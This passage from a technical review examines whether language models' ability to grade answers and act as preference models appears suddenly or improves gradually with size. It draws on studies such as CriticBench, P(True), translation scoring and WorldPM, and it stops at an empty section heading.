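Loss can fall smoothly even if models learn each skill suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a model's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a piece or not. Models learn the most frequently useful pieces first, and the *k*-th piece is useful with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1). If every piece reduces the loss by the same amount where it applies, the loss after a model has learned *n* pieces is approximately

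$$L_n \approx L_\infty + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here *c* is a constant, and the second term comes from the pieces that the model has not yet learned. For example, if *α* is 1, 39% of the removable loss remains after one piece, 24% after two, 13% after four and 7% after eight. Each later piece reduces the loss so little that the curve looks smooth. If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size, which gives the familiar power law.

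Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset of 500 small tasks. In each task, a network had to work out whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Some tasks appeared much more often than others, following a power law. The networks learned each task quite suddenly, while the overall loss fell as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had designed the data to suit it.

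They then measured how Pythia models' loss on each of about 10 million tokens of ordinary text changed with model size. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one size, as the theory predicts when a single piece is enough. On most, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens "polygenic", after traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that several pieces contribute to each prediction. Gradual learning could produce the same pattern. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a related theory that supports the power law in the frequency of the pieces but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel.

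### How well researchers can forecast the changes

Forecasts are most reliable after an ability has begun to appear. Lourie and colleagues found predictable improvement on only 39% of 46 tasks, and they showed that a forecast can depend on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, one training dataset looked better than another when they measured loss on web text but worse when they measured it on code. Another test, BoolQ, showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were too similar. A set of models that covers a narrow range of sizes could hide real improvement in the same way.

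Researchers at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted accuracy on 12 benchmarks from training computation, with an average error of about 2 percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as the models used to fit the formula. But they excluded results less than 5 points above chance from the fit because these were too noisy. Their method can therefore predict how an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will appear. This probably explains part of the disagreement with Lourie and colleagues, whose tasks included some with sudden breakthroughs.

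Van Adrichem and colleagues gave their models hints, which provided information from the flat part of the curve. One family scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² training operations, but when the models could see half the words of a worked solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. However, the researchers averaged three seeds at every level of computation except the largest, and averaging would hide any split between successful and failed runs.

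Poorly tuned small models can also make a forecast unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters with different hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. They found an accurate scaling law for loss when they tried 256 combinations at each size, but could not find a reliable one with 4 or 16. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, so a developer who does the same small amount of tuning at every size may overstate the larger models' advantage.

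Another kind of forecast predicts when an ability will appear during a particular training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. Before induction appeared, the models formed an attention head that concentrates on the previous token. The runs formed this head in almost the same order as they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. The head's formation gave a median of 975 steps' notice, about 15% of the training time. Training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

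Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new runs without changing it. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a new language. The rule failed when the learning rate or batch size changed, because it added a fixed number of steps to the time of the signal. A revised rule that multiplied the time of the signal by a constant was right in all five runs of a further test.

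The signal also gave false alarms in a language where attention to the previous token was useful for other reasons. It appeared in all ten runs that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Also requiring an early change in the model's outputs removed these false alarms. Howe doesn't claim that the method is ready for frontier models. It covers one ability in very small models, and it depends on knowing which internal change comes first. Researchers would have to find such a change for grading before they could apply the method to it. Even then, the method would forecast when a model will acquire an ability during training, not how large the model has to be.

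In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. Researchers disagreed about how unpredictable these changes are, and it was unclear whether new methods would make them easier to forecast. The report's example is the addition of large numbers, which improved sharply when researchers prompted models to work step by step. Because that jump depended on the prompt, a forecast based on one way of prompting could fail even if the model's training went as expected. The results with hints came later in the year and are a reason for more optimism.

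### What the accounts predict for grading

A grader has to read both answers in a pair, know the subject, find the important flaw, apply the criteria and give a verdict in the required form. Whether its accuracy rises suddenly depends largely on how these skills combine. If different pairs test different skills, the quantization model predicts that overall accuracy will rise fairly smoothly, even if the grader acquires each skill suddenly. If every pair requires all of the skills, the gains multiply, as with exact match over several tokens. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same reasoning to abilities composed of several skills.

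Suppose a grader has three independent skills and guesses whenever it lacks one it needs. As the reliability of each skill rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, accuracy rises from 75% to 85% to 95% if each pair needs only one skill. If each pair needs all three, accuracy rises from 56% to 67% to 86%. Accuracy starts lower in the second case, and the second gain is larger than the first, even though the skills improve at the same rate in both cases.

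The largest jumps should come from a skill that every pair requires and that the model learns suddenly. Producing a valid verdict is one candidate, and finding the corresponding passages in two long answers may be another. In artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues found that longer inputs made the right attention patterns much harder to learn, and with the longest inputs the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the right pattern, the models learned almost immediately. By analogy, graders might improve suddenly on long proofs while improving steadily on short answers, although these experiments used small networks and are weak evidence for this.

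The loss-threshold account predicts that graders will improve from the start on easy comparisons and stay near chance on difficult ones until their pre-training loss is low enough. It also predicts that two graders with the same loss and the same training text will judge equally well, even if one is much larger. This is hard to test on commercial graders because losses measured on different training data aren't comparable and instruction tuning can change performance after pre-training.

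If random scaling applies to grading, one small grader's failure doesn't show that its size is too small. Another run with the same data and settings might succeed, and training several graders at each size would show how often this happens. Reporting results separately for different kinds of pairs would also help, because sudden gains on many separate skills can produce the same smooth curve in overall accuracy as gradual gains on all of them.

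## Early reports that only large models can grade

Between 2021 and 2023, several research teams reported that language models could grade only above a certain size. The small models they tested did fail, but most of the reported thresholds depended on which answers the researchers chose, how they had trained the models, or which two methods they compared. These thresholds are therefore weak evidence that grading skill appears suddenly.

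### Judging tasks on the 2022 list

Wei and colleagues' 2022 list of emergent abilities includes three tasks that resemble grading. They put the threshold at 7.1 billion parameters for recognising toxic comments and for checking facts against a supplied text, both in Google DeepMind's Gopher family. The threshold they give for self-evaluation, in which a model estimates whether its own answer is right, is 52 billion parameters, in a model from Anthropic.

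Only the toxicity threshold marks the size at which models began to beat guessing. The other two thresholds come from the part of the list on prompting and training techniques. Wei and colleagues counted a technique as emergent if it gave no benefit, or did harm, until the model was large enough. A small model could therefore be fairly good at a task and still fall below the threshold, because the technique did not yet improve on the alternative. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, reports that models of every size beat the fact-checking baseline when they were given the evidence, and that those above 1 billion parameters roughly matched a model trained for the task.

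The toxicity result is harder to explain away. The researchers measured it by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The smaller models scored 0.5 or less, and the largest scored about 0.76. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the comments, so a general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain a score of 0.5, and AUC has no cut-off at which a small change in probability flips a verdict. The small models evidently had little ability to recognize toxicity. But the Gopher family has no models between 1.4 and 7.1 billion parameters or between 7.1 and 280 billion, so these results can't show whether the skill appeared suddenly.

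### Self-evaluation with P(True)

The 52-billion-parameter threshold comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). A model first answers a question. The researchers then show it the question and the proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A).

Kadavath and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All were trained on 850 billion tokens, so the amount of training data didn't vary with model size. The questions covered trivia, missing words, arithmetic, GSM8K word problems and HumanEval programming tasks. In almost all cases, self-evaluation improved with model size. Wei and colleagues listed P(True) as an ability that emerges at 52 billion parameters because only the largest model did better with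 it than with a more standard method, which compares the probabilities of the listed answer options. But one method can overtake another while both improve steadily, so this result isn't evidence of a jump in either.

The choice of metric can hide progress here as well as exaggerate it. On arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval, Brier scores seemed to show little benefit from size. Kadavath and colleagues explain that the small models got nearly every question wrong, so they could get an excellent Brier score by rejecting everything. For example, a small model that solves 2% of the problems and always gives a P(True) of 0 would score 0.02. A larger model that solves half of them, and gives 0.8 to every right answer and 0.2 to every wrong one, would score 0.04, which is worse, even though only the larger model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

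Another of their measures can exaggerate the gain. They compared a model's accuracy on all its answers with its accuracy on those it had given a P(True) above 0.5. The difference grew with model size, which they took as a sign that models were improving faster at checking answers than at producing them. But the difference can grow even if checking doesn't improve. Suppose a grader approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 2% of a model's answers are right, about 8% of the approved ones will be. If 50% are right, 80% of the approved ones will be.

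In the most useful experiment, Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size evaluate answers written by models of every size. They used AUC to measure how well each grader separated right answers from wrong ones. Larger graders did better, and answers from smaller models were always easier to grade. Because the different graders evaluated the same answers, differences in difficulty can't explain the improvement.

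Their results also show how a good grader could appear useless. With a fixed prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher values of P(True) to right answers than to wrong ones. But on arithmetic, almost all of its answers got more than 0.5. If the researchers had asked only for a verdict, the model would have approved nearly every answer and scored about 50% on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Adding more worked examples to the prompt mainly corrected this overconfidence and did less to improve the ranking of the answers. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before it judged one of them helped with short answers, but less with long solutions and code.

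### The critique benchmark

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) made the most direct claim that grading is emergent. It defined critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries" and introduced a benchmark, CriticBench, to measure it. The questions came from GSM8K, HumanEval and TruthfulQA, the last of which contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

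Google's PaLM-2 models wrote the answers, making 64 attempts at each mathematics or TruthfulQA question and 100 at each programming task. The researchers labelled the resulting answers, about 780,000 in all, automatically by comparing them with the key or running the code against tests. They then kept 3,234, half of them right and half wrong: 1,136 in mathematics, 1,082 in code and 1,016 from TruthfulQA.

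They deliberately chose difficult cases. For mathematics and TruthfulQA, they kept questions on which the model had produced the right result about as often as its most common wrong one, and each wrong answer they used gave that wrong result. For code, they preferred programs that passed most of the tests but not all. They also favoured longer chains of reasoning and dropped answers from the two smallest PaLM-2 models because their quality was very low.

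Luo and colleagues tested several sizes of PaLM-2 and of Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2, all without instruction tuning. Each model saw a few examples, wrote an analysis of the answer and then gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers ran each model eight times and averaged its accuracy. On mathematics and TruthfulQA, every model of medium size or smaller performed about as well as guessing, and only PaLM-2-L, the largest PaLM-2 model, was clearly better. On code, PaLM-2-L scored 54.14%. With 1,082 items, that is more than two standard errors above 50%, so it probably had some skill, but too little to be of much use. The researchers concluded that their results support the view that critique is an emergent ability.

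Two-way accuracy can make steady progress look sudden, as in the earlier example of a grader biased towards the first answer, but that probably explains only part of this result. Luo and colleagues averaged eight verdicts, which varied from run to run, so a grader slightly more likely to be right would usually have scored slightly higher. A strong bias towards one verdict could still hide some skill. The researchers also counted a missing verdict as "correct", which would give 50% to a grader that never produced one, but they report that missing verdicts were rare.

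The selection of questions is a more serious problem. Suppose a grader solves the problem itself and approves the answer if the two results match. It reaches the right result with probability *c* and the common wrong result with probability *w*. It then approves a right answer with probability *c* and rejects the common wrong one with probability 1 − *w*. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

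$$\tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(c-w)$$

The following invented graders work this way.

| Grader | Reaches the right result | Reaches the common wrong result | Grading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Medium | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| Large | 60% | 20% | 70% |

The medium grader is seven times as likely as the small one to solve the problem, but both score 50%. The benchmark includes only questions for which *c* and *w* were similar in the model that wrote the answer. A PaLM-2 model that graded by solving the problem again would therefore score close to chance on its own answers, and would do better only on questions that had confused a weaker model. Real graders also read the solution, so this can't be the whole explanation. But it is consistent with Luo and colleagues' results without this filter, where PaLM-2 graded more accurately on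 questions if the models were more certain of the answer. The filter tends to exclude those questions.

The reports also cover too few model sizes to show a jump in accuracy. The claim depends largely on one model, PaLM-2-L, scoring better than the next size down. Google has not published the parameter counts, so we don't know how much larger PaLM-2-L is. Accuracy could have risen steadily between the two sizes.

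Luo and colleagues also had PaLM-2 models of different sizes grade answers from models of different sizes. Larger models were generally good at grading the answers of smaller ones, probably because smaller models make more obvious mistakes. This agrees with Kadavath's results. Models had more trouble grading their own answers. Self-critique improved with size on mathematics, but it stayed near chance at every size on TruthfulQA, and every model did badly on code. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can catch an arithmetic slip by checking its work, whereas a misconception that produced a wrong answer will also make that answer look right. If so, a larger model would be better at self-critique only where its size also corrected the misconception.

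Even weak self-critique had some value. On GSM8K, the researchers had models answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer. When a model was uncertain, it first discarded the answers it judged to be wrong. This raised accuracy from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2 and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4.

### Scoring translations

Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, reported that their method worked only with GPT-3.5 and larger models. They asked nine OpenAI models to rate translated sentences and averaged the ratings to score each translation system. The translations were from English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English, with about 2,000 source sentences for each language pair. Professional translators had already marked the errors. The main metric was the share of system pairs that the model ranked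 in the same order as the professionals.

The experiment used four prompts, each with and without a human reference translation. Two prompts asked for a score from 0 to 100, one for a rating of one to five stars, and one for a choice between five verbal descriptions of quality. Across these eight versions, the older GPT-3 models Babbage and Curie ranked between 35% and 62% of the pairs correctly. Davinci-002, the first of the GPT-3.5 models, ranked 78% to 88% correctly, and GPT-4 88% to 91%. The best conventional metric in the comparison ranked 85% correctly.

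The two smallest models, GPT-2 and Ada, failed to answer in the right form, so their results don't show whether they could recognise a good translation. Ada sometimes continued the scale in the prompt, inventing descriptions for further numbers, instead of giving a score.

Curie's results are more informative because its share of valid answers varied so much with the prompt. With one of the 0-to-100 prompts and no reference, 89% of its answers were invalid, and Kocmi and Federmann had to repeat the request with more randomness until they got a usable score. But when they asked it to choose a description and supplied a reference, only 12 of 106,758 answers were invalid. The table shows how three models did with that prompt. The last column gives Kendall's tau, averaged over the three language pairs. It measures how well the models' ratings of individual sentences agree with the professionals'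 ratings in rank order, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Model | Invalid answers | System pairs ranked correctly | Sentence-level agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 12 | 43.4% | −0.03 |
| Davinci-002 | 0 | 79.6% | 0.21 |
| Davinci-003 | 0 | 85.4% | 0.26 |

Curie almost always gave a valid answer, so a failure to follow the format can't explain its score here. Its answers were simply unrelated to quality. Its best result, 61.7% with the same prompt and no reference, was probably luck, because its sentence-level agreement was again about zero.

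Rankings average out many errors on single sentences. Without a reference, GPT-4 gave about 60% of sentences a score of 95 and still ranked 88% of system pairs correctly. If Curie had judged individual sentences even slightly better than chance, its rankings would probably have shown it. Averaging could have exaggerated the gap between Curie and Davinci-002, but the sentence-level results also show a clear difference.

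The experiment can't show that size caused the gap. Davinci-002 is from a later generation than Curie, and OpenAI trained it differently and released few details. Kocmi and Federmann ordered the models by estimated power or release date, which is reasonable for someone choosing a model but isn't an ordering by size. Even if size were the only difference, the experiment included no model between the two in size. Curie is usually identified with the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and Davinci with the 175-billion-parameter one, the same 26-fold gap that made some of GPT-3's improvements in arithmetic look sudden.

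A model that scores low with one prompt may still be able to grade. Without a reference, GPT-3.5-turbo ranked 84% to 88% of the system pairs correctly with three of the prompts. When it had to choose a verbal description, it ranked only 62% correctly, and its sentence-level agreement dropped to about zero. Curie did badly with all eight versions, so a lack of skill is the likelier explanation for its scores. However, Kocmi and Federmann used only its written answers, and its probabilities might have contained information that the answers didn't.

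### Comparisons with more gradual gains

Other studies from the same period found that models well below the largest size could already grade. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested whether a language model could replace people in choosing the better of two summaries. PaLM 2 XS agreed with the human preference 62.7% of the time, PaLM 2 S 73.8% and PaLM 2 L 78.0%. The gain from XS to S was more than twice the gain from S to L. The paper suggests the smaller models may have done worse partly because they had a stronger position bias.

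These models come from the same family that Luo and colleagues tested, and both studies scored two-way choices. The small PaLM 2 was near chance at finding errors in carefully selected answers but well above chance at comparing summaries. The threshold Luo and colleagues found therefore applies to a difficult kind of grading, not to grading in general. Summaries may also be easier to compare because some of the differences people care about are visible on the surface.

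Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tested whether language models could supervise the training of a chatbot. The models had to choose the more helpful, honest and harmless reply in each of 438 pairs. The researchers wrote 217 of the pairs for this study because models could already judge the 221 older ones with well over 90% accuracy. Many of the new pairs involved subtle forms of harm, including some in which an evasive reply was worse than a harmless and helpful one.

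Bai and colleagues compared ordinary language models of up to 52 billion parameters with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements. The ordinary models improved with size, and reasoning step by step before choosing helped the larger ones significantly. Averaging the probabilities from five chains of reasoning gave another small gain. The paper shows the results by size only as a graph, but they thought the trend was regular enough to predict that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the preference models. The trend suggests a skill that improves gradually rather than one that is absent until some threshold, although they didn't test the prediction with a larger model.

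They also found that when the grader didn't reason first, training the chatbot's preference model on the grader's probabilities worked much better than training it on verdicts recorded as ones and zeros. After reasoning, the grader usually assigned almost all the probability to one reply. The researchers got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the grader's choice but removed most of its confidence. A model whose verdicts are only slightly better than chance could therefore still provide a useful training signal, as long as the signal reflects its uncertainty.

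### Later small graders

Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that the model size at which an ability first appears isn't fixed, and that better training data could lower it. Later results from small graders support this. Wang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Peng and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B. Both models graded far better than chance, though they are well below the 52 billion parameters that Wei and colleagues listed for self-evaluation. Developers had trained both to follow instructions, unlike the base models that Luo and colleagues tested.

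Neither test used the filtered answers or the translations from 2023, so we can't tell how much those thresholds have dropped. Very small models can still fail on hard comparisons, as the smallest Qwen3 did on LLMBar.

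## Preference models trained at different sizes

The models in the early studies differed in their ability to follow a prompt as well as their ability to judge. Preference models partly avoid this problem. They output a number, so a small model can't fail by replying in the wrong form, and a developer can train every size on the same judgements. In studies that have done this, larger preference models are usually better at recognising correct answers, but the results on matters of taste are mixed.

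### Learning from pairs

Developers usually make a preference model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single score. To train it on labelled pairs, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns the two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here *r_A* and *r_B* are the scores of the two answers. The loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the answer people preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on differences in score. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, so a score means little by itself.

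Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is about 0.73. If people prefer A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If they prefer B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly. A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.69 whichever answer people prefer, so this is the chance level.

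In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) looked for a cheaper alternative to human labels. They first trained preference models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on reverted vandalism from Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them on smaller datasets. With this first stage, the models needed far fewer fine-tuning examples, especially the large ones.

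### WorldPM

For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The preferred answer in each pair was the one with more net votes, counting the asker's acceptance as an extra vote. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair only once, and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets.

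Three of the sets contain deceptive answers, such as ones with inserted factual errors or fluent ones that miss the point. Six contain questions with definite answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge, science and instruction following. The other three record subjective preferences: votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing chatbots), trained annotators' ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and judgements by GPT-4. The table shows how the loss changed as the amount of training data grew.

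| Test sets | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Definite answers | No improvement on any set | Fell slightly on two sets, rose on some harder ones | Fell on all six |
| Subjective preference | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The loss on deceptive answers fell as a power law at every model size, but the loss on subjective preference soon levelled off or even rose. On subjective preference, the 7B and 72B models did about equally well, while the 1.5B model's results clearly differed from theirs.

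Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, the model trained on StackExchange votes scored 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora, and StackExchange also came first on the other four benchmarks. The models learned something from StackExchange that was not tied to its topics, since training on votes from its mathematics board alone gave 83.3% on RewardBench and predicted Chatbot Arena votes as well as training on the whole forum. Averaged over the five benchmarks, a model trained on answers that had won by one or two votes scored 70.3%, about the same as the 70.7% for a model trained on margins of at least eleven votes.

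### Whether the objective results show emergence

Wang and colleagues describe the results on definite answers as emergent in the sense Wei and colleagues defined in 2022. Their metric is continuous, so counting verdicts as right or wrong can't fully explain the pattern. Practice with multiple-choice questions moved the threshold on MMLU, but it is an unlikely explanation here because a preference model never has to choose a letter.

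Three sizes can't show a sharp threshold, especially when the 7B model has nearly five times as many parameters as the smallest and the 72B model has ten times as many as the 7B. The 7B results also look like a partial success, with improvement on code and instruction-following sets but rising loss on harder ones, including GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. This pattern would fit a gradual account, in which harder subjects need larger models and the range of subjects a model can judge grows steadily with size. It would also fit the loss-threshold account, in which each hard task becomes possible only when the underlying model has learned enough.

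Log loss can also mislead, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. In this invented example, a preference model is right on 70% of pairs throughout, and its two scores differ by the same amount on every pair.

| Size of the gap | Confidence in its choice | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 70% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 95% | 70% | 0.95 |

The model's loss goes from better than chance to much worse than chance, although its choices stay exactly the same. The 7B model's rising loss on hard questions therefore doesn't prove that it was getting worse at choosing the right answer. It may have been getting more confident without learning more.

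Accuracy results in the same paper suggest that larger models do better, but unevenly. Wang and colleagues trained 7B and 72B models, without the StackExchange stage, on the same public set of about 800,000 preference pairs.

| Test | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 67.6% | 78.5% |
| MBPP-Plus (short programs) | 72.0% | 81.0% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 56.8% | 62.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.9% | 63.3% |
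| MATH (competition mathematics) | 78.8% | 79.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 65.5% | 67.6% |

The larger model scored 11 points higher than the 7B model on MMLU-Pro but almost no higher on MATH. The 7B model scored above 50% on every test, so it already had some of the ability that the StackExchange results might suggest it lacked.

Much smaller models can recognise correct answers too, given different training. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained preference models on 26 million pairs they selected using human annotators and language models. Their smallest, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 68.3% on the benchmark that supplied four of WorldPM's six objective test sets. Qwen3 is newer than Qwen2.5, so the data may not fully explain this score. Still, a failure at 1.5 billion parameters in one experiment doesn't establish a minimum size for the task.

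The one sudden change during training came after about 12.6 million pairs, when the 72B model's training loss dropped abruptly and its gradient, which determines how training adjusts the parameters, briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. That is possible, but they describe no matching jump on the test sets, and a temporary instability or a change in the mix of data could look similar. When they fine-tuned earlier versions of the model on other preference data, the version that had seen only 5 million pairs already showed substantial gains, so the model had learned much of what was useful long before the drop.

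### Why subjective preference looked flat

People often prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, and Wang and colleagues suspected that this was hiding progress. To test this, they used style control, which estimates how well a model predicts the labels once differences in style have been taken into account. For each pair, they combined the gap between the model's scores, *D*, with a set of style differences, *Z*:

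$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z$$

The style features are length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. The researchers fit *α* and *β* to the labels by minimizing the same log loss used in training. If raters like long answers, *β* accounts for that preference, so models that don't favor long answers are no longer at a disadvantage. Because the result measures the scores and style features together, it shows how much the model could contribute to a prediction, not how well it predicts alone.

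Style control made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena votes and the GPT-4 judgements, and the difference grew with model size and training data. With style control, the 72B model did better than the 7B model except on the GPT-4 judgements, where it was still slightly worse. A conflict over style therefore partly explains why the larger model had not done better without it.

The training curves help explain the conflict. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They agreed with voters on 82% of the StackExchange pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where voters preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and slowly rose on the second. Larger models and longer training both weakened the link between a model's choices and length. As that link weakens, a model will score worse on a test whose raters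 still favor longer answers.

The choice of rater also mattered in a second experiment. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each question, used WorldPM to pick the best, and had a prompted grader assess the picks. On Arena Hard, where the grader's instructions include concision as a criterion, the 72B WorldPM's picks were much better than the 7B version's and kept improving as the training data grew to 10 million pairs. AlpacaEval's instructions have no such criterion, and the larger model's advantage there was clear only after correcting for length.

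But style can't be the whole explanation. The results on the ratings by trained annotators also didn't improve with more training, and controlling for style hardly changed them. On the other two sets, more data still didn't help once style was controlled for. General overconfidence can't explain the lack of improvement either, because fitting *α* rescales the scores and would correct it. Wang and colleagues leave the question open, but suspect that StackExchange voters and the raters also disagree about qualities other than style.

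Some of the labels are wrong. In one example from Chatbot Arena, the question was whether *a* + *c* always divides *b* + *d* when *a* divides *b* and *c* divides *d*. It doesn't, because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. One answer gave this counterexample and the other gave a false proof, and the voter chose the false proof. WorldPM scored the correct answer at 0.76 and the false proof at −1.84. By the Bradley-Terry formula, its loss on this pair is 2.67, while a model that couldn't tell the answers apart would have a loss of only 0.69. With labels like this, a better model can have a higher loss. The researchers picked the example to make this point, so it can't be used to estimate how common such votes are.

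Wrong labels shrink any measured improvement, but they don't explain why WorldPM's accuracy got no higher than it did. In the comparison of forums, the 7B model trained on StackExchange correctly predicted 62.8% of the Chatbot Arena votes. Liu and colleagues' models were much more accurate on the same benchmark, and their accuracy rose with each increase in model size.

| Liu and colleagues' Qwen3 models | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
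|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes | 65.3% | 67.6% | 69.5% | 70.6% |

Liu and colleagues' preference model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 77.3%. A preference model can therefore learn a good deal from these votes, and larger models can learn more. The most likely reason for WorldPM's flat curve is a mismatch between its training labels and the test labels. Liu and colleagues drew on more than 40 public sources, some of which probably resemble Chatbot Arena more closely than StackExchange does.

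In their results, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters within Qwen3 added 5.3 points, less than the 6.7 points gained by switching from the 8B Qwen3 to the 8B Llama, with the same preference data. Data quality also mattered. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve the starting model's score, whereas adding selected pairs kept raising it.

### Other studies of size

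NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) provides the most direct check on WorldPM. It reports training Qwen2.5-Instruct models, from the same family of base models, at four sizes on 82,000 preference pairs. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes preference models of several sizes for judging code. The table compares their accuracy with Liu and colleagues' Qwen3 models on a third benchmark.

| Study | Benchmark | Accuracy from smallest to largest |
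|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | RewardBench | 92.0% (7B), 93.2% (14B), 93.6% (32B), 95.2% (72B) |
| *CodeScaler* | RM-Bench | 78.8% (1.7B), 82.9% (4B), 84.1% (8B) |
| Liu and colleagues | JudgeBench | 67.6% (0.6B), 72.9% (1.7B), 69.5% (4B), 73.4% (8B) |

None of these model series shows a sudden jump in scores as size increases. The gains on RewardBench look small because the scores are near the maximum, but the 72B model made about 40% fewer errors than the 7B model. On JudgeBench, the 4B model did worse than the 1.7B model.

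Results from NVIDIA and from Liu and colleagues also support WorldPM's finding about style. The NVIDIA team observed that its smaller preference models were influenced more by an answer's style than by its overall quality. Liu and colleagues report results on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the right and wrong answers. When style favoured the right answer, all four Qwen3 models scored between 90% and 93%, so a test made up only of these easier pairs would have shown almost no benefit from size. When style favoured the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 54.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% at 8 billion.

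A poor match between the base model and the training method can outweigh any of these gains. The NVIDIA team also tried the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which has an optional mode for reasoning at length before it answers. As a preference model, it scored 46.4% on RewardBench with that mode on and 91.7% with it off, still below the older Qwen2.5 of the same size.

Pre-training on forum votes seems to help most when other preference data are scarce. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72B models on about 7,000 preference pairs, starting from WorldPM, which was pre-trained on forum votes, raised accuracy on a set of coding questions from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 pairs, it raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.5%. In NVIDIA's experiments, a model that started from WorldPM did better early in training, but one that started from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model did slightly better after longer training.

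Two studies report that size matters less. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that preference models that output a score improved only marginally up to 70 billion parameters, while those that write out a verdict improved substantially from 7 to 32 billion. But it compared finished models that differed in more than size, and the gains in NVIDIA's more controlled comparison continued up to 72 billion. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict particular users' preferences, reports a "stark decoupling" between size and performance. Yet in one family it tested, InternLM2, the 7B model beat the 1.8B model by 13 to 19 points in all three subject areas, so differences between families may have hidden the effect of size within them.

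### When the test misses the difference

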